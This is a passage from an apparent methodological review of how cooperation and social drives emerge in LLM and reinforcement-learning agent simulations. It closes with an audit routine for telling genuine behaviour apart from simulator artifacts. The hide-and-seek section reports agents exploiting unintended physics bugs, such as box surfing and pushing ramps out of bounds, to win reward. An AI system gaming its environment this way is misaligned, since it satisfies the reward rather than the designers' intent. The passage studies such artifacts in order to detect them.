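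The other stories concern honest reporting to a business partner and environmentally safe production. A neutral version of each game has the same structure without a moral story. The prompts gave the agents no explicit goal. The table gives the share of cooperative choices for all nine models. The shares are averaged over two opponents, one that always cooperated and one that always defected, and over games with and without a risk of early elimination.

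| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The opponents never reacted, so cooperating couldn't earn an agent anything later. In a repeated game, a model might still cooperate as if the opponent could return the favor, but it could do the same in the neutral version. The difference between the columns is therefore good evidence that the moral stories made the models give up payoff. GPT-4o's payoff fell from 80% to 32% on a scale from the worst possible result to the best.

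The stories may have worked by making the models care about users, or by reminding them how a respectable company behaves. Most models behaved best when dishonesty would hurt a business partner and worst when violating privacy would hurt outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, since they were partners in the first story and competitors in the second. If the models behaved well mainly out of concern for victims, that concern would have to be much weaker for outsiders.

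Another version could keep the moral wording but remove the victim, for example by stating that all the "private" data belongs to invented people. A model that cares about users would then have no reason to give up profit, while one that reacts to words such as "privacy" might still give it up.

Three paraphrases of two of the set-ups changed the share of moral choices made by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.8 percentage points on average. The risk of elimination had a larger effect, with all nine models behaving less morally when a low payoff could end the game.

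### Morality written into the prompt

Some simulations set the agents' morality in advance. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a hunter-gatherer society where language-model agents collect plants, hunt, share, rob, fight and reproduce. Each agent's profile assigns it one of four moral types. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who help them, kin-focused agents help relatives, and selfish agents help nobody. Before each action, the agent must check whether its plan fits its type.

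The prompt therefore sets each agent's morality, as the researchers acknowledge. They describe individual behaviour as instruction-following and treat only the population's development, meaning which types survive, as emergent. Another model inferred agents' types from their behaviour with an accuracy of 0.89, which indicates how well the agents followed their prompts. Without the memory, planning and reflection modules, the accuracy was 0.67.

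The profile corresponds to the innate drive in the earlier tests, and the selfish type resembles a selfish baseline. The simulation can show how each disposition fares in a given world. Each of the 20 runs began with two agents of each type. Universal agents were still present at the end of 12 runs, reciprocal agents at the end of 10, kin-focused agents at the end of 8 and selfish agents at the end of 4. But the world rewards cooperation, because hunting in groups succeeds more often and spreads the risk of injury. The helpers' survival therefore reflects those environment payoffs as well as their assigned morals.

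The design also lacks agents with no assigned type. Running the same society with the moral lines deleted from every profile would show the model's default behavior, and comparing each type with those agents would show how much the prompt adds to that behavior or takes away from it.

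## Simulator faults that look like social behaviour

Agents in a simulation can share, gather or take turns for reasons that exist only in the program. The code may move them in a fixed order, train them all on one another's experience, or let them produce offspring without using any energy. A simulator artifact is behaviour that comes from a program's bookkeeping, physics or training set-up rather than from the situation the program represents. Some artifacts arise because the program creates a payoff that nobody planned, for example through a rule that ends an episode. Others arise because the program changes what agents know or how they learn, so they can persist even after an experimenter removes every payoff for helping.

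### One network for many agents

Programmers often use the same neural network for every agent, a practice called parameter sharing, because training one network takes less computing than training several. Each agent chooses its actions from its own observations, but the network is trained on the experience of all the agents.

When agents share a network, one agent's reward can change another agent's behaviour. Suppose each of five agents can help a neighbour, which lowers the helper's reward by 1, and the environment gives nothing in return. Four have a sympathy drive that adds 1.5 for helping, so they gain 0.5 overall. The fifth is selfish and loses 1. If the network's inputs don't identify the agent it is controlling, it learns from the average, (4 × 0.5 − 1)/5 = 0.2, and all five agents help. With three sympathetic agents and two selfish ones, the average is −0.1 and nobody helps. The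 experimenter included the selfish agents as a control, but in both cases they behave exactly like the sympathetic ones.

Sharing a policy can also make purely selfish agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that tries cooperating with a defector sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0 and learns not to repeat it. If both players use one network and it switches from defection to cooperation, both players switch at once and each payoff rises from 1 to 3. The proof by Bertrand and colleagues that Q-learners can escape from mutual defection relied on both players using the same table.

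Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put 900 agents with no social drive on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. The agents cooperated far more when one network controlled them all than when ten networks each controlled 90 agents scattered at random. The gap was so wide that Weng and Lee had to set different cut-offs for a collapse of cooperation, 55% with one network and 15% with ten. Each of the ten networks also learned from a tenth as many agents, which may explain part of the difference.

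When agents shared one network, cooperation fell steadily as they explored more. This fits the explanation above, because random exploration makes agents try cooperating one at a time. Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the network's internal representations, in which cooperative and defecting behaviour became harder to tell apart. Under either explanation, a laboratory that used a shared network and little exploration could mistake the resulting cooperation for the effect of a drive.

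Pooling experience in one memory can mislead learners in another way. Suppose agents helped each other 90% of the time early in training and 10% later, and the memory holds equal amounts of experience from each period. Helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and receiving help raises it by 3.

| Experience in memory | Average payoff when an agent helps | Average payoff when it refuses |
|---|---|---|
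| Early period | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Later period | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both periods together | 1.46 | 0.54 |

Refusing earns 1 more in each period, yet helping looks better in the combined record, because most of the helping happened while partners were helping too. Agents with separate networks can make the same mistake if their habits happen to change together. With a shared network, their habits always do. (Weng and Lee's memory held only about the last 100 steps, so this effect was probably small in their experiment.)

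Retraining the agents with a separate network and memory for each tests whether sharing caused their cooperation. If selfish agents cooperate with a shared network but not with separate ones, the sharing produced the cooperation. Likewise, if an agent with a social drive stops helping after this change, the sharing produced the helping. Willis and colleagues avoided sharing from the start so that different agents could adopt different policies.

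Researchers often run several copies of one language model as the agents in a simulation. These copies may coordinate simply because they respond alike to similar prompts. A simple check is to replace some of them with other models. In the *OpenSocialJax* experiments described earlier, Claude earned far less among different models than among its own copies.

### Access to another agent's reward

A social drive needs some measure of how others are doing. The easiest one to program is the other agent's exact reward, which the code can copy from one variable to another. No animal or robot receives this number. Simulated agents that receive it can respond immediately and without error to how others are doing, which makes them look very perceptive.

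This shortcut, like looking up a neighbour's food level, is a fault only if the experimenter concludes that the drive would also work in a creature that has to judge others by watching them.

In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tested whether social drives still work without this access. Each agent had its own network and trained a model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applied the model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. The researchers call the resulting drives self-referenced social preferences.

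An agent can only recognise rewards that it has experienced itself. One that only cleaned the river would eventually forget how much reward an apple gives, so each agent stored its own rewarded moments and kept training its model on them.

The three test worlds were Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room. Escape Room has a lever and a door. In a group of five, at least three agents must pull the lever at the same moment, and each of them loses 1 for doing so. Every agent at the door then earns 10, while the agents at the lever get none of this reward. The best possible total for the group is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.

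The table shows average group totals over eight runs for selfish agents, inequity-averse agents and benevolent agents, which gain when others do well.

| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 211 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 657 |
| Benevolent, own estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 416 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | −1,935 |
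| Inequity-averse, own estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 271 |

Agents therefore did not need direct access to rewards to cooperate in any of the three games. In Clean Up, using estimated rewards also led to a fairer division. Among benevolent agents with the true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing. With estimates, the poorest collected 83 apples. The inequity-averse agents with estimates shared the apples and the work almost equally, and the poorest of them collected about 250 apples.

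Those agents also collected more than inequity-averse agents with the true rewards, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only the agents with estimates had a forecast of what others would earn. The forecast kept them from treating a cleaner as badly off just before new apples grew. Without it, they collected about half as much, which would put them behind the agents with the true rewards.

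Estimated rewards worked less well in Commons Harvest, where benevolent agents using them collected over a third less than those given the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the reward model was poor. It relied on image features the network had learned for choosing actions, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what it learned. Inequity-averse agents with the true rewards did far worse still, because they fired at one another.

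The method had a different problem when each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window around itself. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards earned nothing in Clean Up. Their estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, so the researchers tried removing the forecast, which raised the total to 111 apples. Agents given the true rewards collected 573 apples without the forecast and none with it. Benevolent agents, which used their estimates differently and had no such forecast, still collected about 1,280.

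During training, each of these agents still received privileged information, the exact observations and actions of the others, which reveals things outside its own view when views are limited. The method also assumes that all agents value the same things. In a further test, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did. Cooperation continued, but even agents given the true rewards ignored the difference, so the test couldn't show whether misjudging another agent's values does harm.

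An experimenter can reduce privileged information step by step. The agents first receive the other agents' exact rewards, then estimate those rewards from the others' full observations, and finally estimate them only from what they can see themselves. If the drive's effect disappears at one step, it depended on the information the agents lost at that step.

### Free energy and faulty physics

PolyWorld, an artificial ecology that Larry Yaeger described in 1994, contains creatures with evolving neural networks that look for food, mate and fight. In early versions, parents didn't have to give their offspring any of their own energy, so every birth added free energy to the world. Creatures in some populations hardly moved. They stayed near their parents and offspring, mated with them, killed them and ate them. An observer who measured only the distance between relatives might have mistaken this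 for family attachment.

The main advantage of staying together for Yaeger's simulated creatures was a ready supply of mates, although they seemed at first to be breeding in order to eat their young. When Yaeger made parents supply their offspring's energy, the behaviour shrank to occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world. But populations that stayed together still appeared when Yaeger removed the food that dead bodies normally left behind. Correcting a fault can therefore reduce a behaviour without confirming the first explanation for it.

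Errors in the energy accounts can also make selfish agents look generous. Suppose a rounding error multiplies food by 1.2 each time an agent passes it to a neighbour. Two selfish agents could pass one unit back and forth ten times and end up with about 6.2. Guo and colleagues include a game, Gift Refinement, in which gifts multiply by design. A token triples when one agent gives it to another, but it can triple only twice, so one token can become nine at most. If a programmer forgot that limit, the agents could keep multiplying tokens by exchanging gifts for ever.

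PolyWorld helps users find energy accounting errors by displaying the difference between the food energy entering and leaving the world, divided by their sum. This ratio should settle near zero if the world conserves energy. A gridworld program can total all the energy before and after each birth, meal and gift, and stop if the total changes without a reason.

Some unphysical rules are deliberate. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes a later version of PolyWorld that controls population size through energy use. Everything a creature does uses more energy as the population approaches its upper limit, and less as it approaches the lower limit. A creature that kills a distant stranger therefore slightly reduces its own energy use, and one that saves a stranger increases it, even though nothing in the visible world connects the two creatures.

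Physics errors can also produce teamwork. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes teams of agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Hiders learned to build shelters, seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps far away.

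The researchers expected this to be the end, but after 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. Real physics would not allow this "box surfing". It worked in the simulator because agents could move themselves without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders responded by working together to lock every box before they built their shelter. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, which Baker and colleagues interpret as a division of labour.

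OpenAI says it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. According to Packt Hub, the company also reported that hiders abused the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when leaving the area carried no penalty, a hider picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly.

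*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, likewise notes that evolution sometimes reveals hidden bugs in code. To find out whether a social behaviour depends on a bug, the experimenter can correct the physics and train the agents again. In hide-and-seek, this would stop agents from pushing themselves forward in mid-air. If the hiders then stop locking unused boxes, they had been doing so to defend against the error. Box surfing appeared so late that inspecting agents early in training would have missed it.

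### Turn order, starting positions and resets

Most programs process agents one after another, often in the same order at every step. Suppose two agents stand equally far from an apple worth 1, and each uses 0.1 of its energy to reach it. If the program always moves agent 1 first, agent 2 loses 0.1 whenever it competes, so it learns to stay where it is. An observer might call this politeness or respect for rank. If the program picks the order at random each time, agent 2 gains 0.4 on average by competing, so after some retraining it should stop holding back. Agents can likewise learn to take turns if the program alternates the order.

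Turn-taking can also come from a delay after eating. In Externality Mushrooms, agents can't move while they digest. If two hungry agents stand beside a single bush and each meal freezes the eater for ten steps, they will take turns eating, as though each were waiting for the other. Two scripted agents that always grab food when they can move would do the same.

Starting positions can make agents look sociable. Two agents that start side by side and wander at random for 25 steps typically end up about 7 squares apart, while two agents placed at random on a 20-by-20 grid are typically 11 or 12 squares apart. So in short episodes, agents that start close together will seem to stay together even if they ignore each other. Resets have the same effect if the program returns injured agents to one spot, because a crowd forms there.

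Creatures can also gather at the edge of a simulated world. Some PolyWorld populations circled the edge, where they met mates and found food left by others that had died on the way. An experimenter can test whether the edge causes the crowding by joining opposite edges, so that a creature leaving on one side returns on the other.

Mohamed and colleagues show how to check whether apparent turn-taking involves coordination. Without a record of past rewards, the same agents in Escape Room lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode. The researchers then gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated rewards and used it to reduce the reward of agents that had been ahead. With this record, each agent in a group of five escaped in at least a quarter of the episodes.

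The agents weren't coordinating, though their behaviour looked like turn-taking. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If they chose independently, the probability that exactly three of the five would pull it is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 0.18, which matches the observed frequency. The agents shared the work over many episodes but couldn't agree on who should do it in a given episode, and the group lost about a quarter of the best possible total.

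Information can also leak from one episode into the next if a program doesn't clear everything at a reset. Episodes in Escape Room last at most five steps, so Mohamed and colleagues had to make sure that a score from one attempt didn't count towards another. Otherwise, an agent could earn credit for a door that opened in a different episode.

### An audit routine

The checks in the table are in rough order of effort. The first three can start with agents that the experimenter has already trained.

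| Check | What the experimenter does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random-action agents | Replaces the trained agents with ones that act at random, and measures helping, gathering and turn-taking as before | Effects of starting positions, resets and delays |
| Identity swap | Exchanges trained networks between agents' places in the program | Roles that belong to a place and not to the agent in it |
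| Shuffled update order | Picks a new random order at every step | False politeness, rank or alternation |
| Unphysical quantities | Changes a number that no creature could sense and leaves everything else as it was | Hidden links between agents |
| Separate weights | Retrains the agents with a network and memory for each | Cooperation that depends on shared learning |
| Second code | Has another programmer rebuild the world from a written description | Bugs and unstated assumptions |

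Random agents may never pick up food or reach a partner, so comparing trained agents with them reveals little about complicated behaviour. It also helps to compare trained agents with simple scripted agents that only look after themselves. If two scripted agents alternate at a bush as regularly as the trained ones do, no social drive is needed to explain the alternation.

If agent 3 always cleans the river, the experimenter can investigate why with an identity swap, such as moving its network to place 5. If that network continues to clean, it has learned the role. If whichever network occupies place 3 does the cleaning, the cause is probably the starting position, the turn order or the way the program numbers its agents. A swap can disrupt the behaviour of networks that have learned to recognise one another by number, so the experimenter should check that they can still find food.

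Shuffling the order may have no immediate effect, because an agent that has learned to give way will keep doing so for a while even if it no longer needs to. The experimenter should therefore let the agents keep training with the new order.

The experimenter can search for unphysical quantities by listing every number the program uses that no creature could sense, such as the step counter, an agent's place in the list, the total population or another agent's reward. The experimenter can then run two copies of the world that differ in only one of these numbers and compare what the agents do and the rewards they receive. In the later PolyWorld, for example, the experimenter could test the effect of total population by adding creatures in a sealed area and checking whether those outside behave differently.

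Weng and Lee found that one unphysical signal can greatly change cooperation. When they gave the shared network information about both how much the agents were exploring and how far training had progressed, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling.

Writing a second program is the most thorough check, but only if the new programmer doesn't translate the old code line by line and copy its errors. Rebuilding a world can change the results a lot. In Guo and colleagues' version of Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom takes 10 steps to digest and a blue one takes 20. If an agent needs five steps to reach each mushroom and we ignore regrowth, it should choose blue ones once the weight it gives the others' points reaches 0.56. With the digestion times that Agapiou and colleagues report, the weight would have to reach 1. An agent with a weight of 0.8 would therefore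 look altruistic with Guo and colleagues' digestion times and selfish with Agapiou and colleagues'.

Written descriptions can contain errors as well. Guo and colleagues make the growth of apples in Clean Up proportional to

(f − θ_d)/(θ_r − θ_d),

limited to values between 0 and 1, where f is the polluted share of the river. They describe θ_d as the lower end of the pollution range and θ_r as the upper end. A programmer who followed this literally would create a river in which apples grow faster as pollution increases, so selfish agents would never clean. The formula gives the intended game if the two are the other way round. With θ_d = 0.4 and θ_r = 0, growth is fastest in a clean river and stops at 40% pollution. Two programmers who compared their results would soon notice the difference.

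### When a simplification matters

A simplification in a simulator is a problem for a particular result only if removing the simplification changes the result. Every simulation simplifies, so an audit will always find something unrealistic, but nobody rejects a gridworld just because real animals don't live on squares.

Parameter sharing is one example, though its effect varies between studies. It made a large difference in Weng and Lee's prisoner's dilemma, but Guo and colleagues found that agents with shared and separate networks had essentially identical learning curves. In hide-and-seek, agents with separate networks went through the same six stages of strategy but needed more experience. Reducing the variety of worlds had a greater effect, because fewer stages then appeared. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave all players the same evolved reward network, which was one of the ways they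 got altruism to evolve.

The experimenter has to compare a measure of the behaviour being studied. Guo and colleagues compared rewards, but two groups can earn the same total even if everyone cleans in one and a single agent does all the cleaning in the other. They also note that separate networks keep agents from converging on uniform conventions. Someone studying how agents divide work would therefore have to repeat the comparison with a measure of who does what.

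Changing the simulator can also change the payoffs, so the selfish baseline needs retraining in each version. As in the cost sweep, the experimenter should compare across versions how much the drive raises the cost at which agents stop helping. If the drive raises that cost by 1.5 in the original world but only 0.2 in a rebuilt one, most of its apparent effect depended on something in the original program.

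No experimenter can test every simplification. The most urgent to test are those that connect agents in ways the simulated world doesn't, such as a shared network, memory or energy budget. These connections can make one agent's behaviour depend on another's welfare without any social drive.
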